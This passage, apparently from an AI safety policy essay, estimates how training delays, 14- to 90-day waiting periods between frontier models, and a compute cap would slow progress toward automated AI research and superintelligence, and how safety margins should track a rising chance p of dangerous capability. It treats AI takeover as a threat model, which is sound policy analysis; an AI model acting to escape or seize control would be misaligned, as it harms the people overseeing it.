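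The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI makes gradual contribution the better working assumption for a laboratory as a whole. But relying on that assumption alone would be rash for a single mild system whose safety depends on a small p. The safety margin should be wide enough to cover the largest plausible rise in p between two tests, which on the middle path is a hundredfold in four months.

### What a delay buys

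Developers can also try to make a mild system's inability last longer by slowing AI progress. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the industry newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

Lifland reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods, and the company recovers most of the lost time.

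Waiting periods do more because they interrupt the feedback from one model to the next. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if developers kept to it throughout, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly weaker than the one still waiting.

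A limit on computing power would go further. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, have an auditor verify it, and move most of the computing power now used for capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover by itself, and would use it to set up a more lasting policy.

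The effect of these delays depends on how p grows. If p doubles every four months, a three-day delay makes it less than 2% lower on any given date, while a one-year delay reduces it to one-eighth of what it would have been. If p doubles every two months, a one-year delay reduces it to 1/64. If p instead stays at one in a million until a threshold and then jumps, a one-year delay doesn't lower p before the jump and only makes the jump happen a year later.
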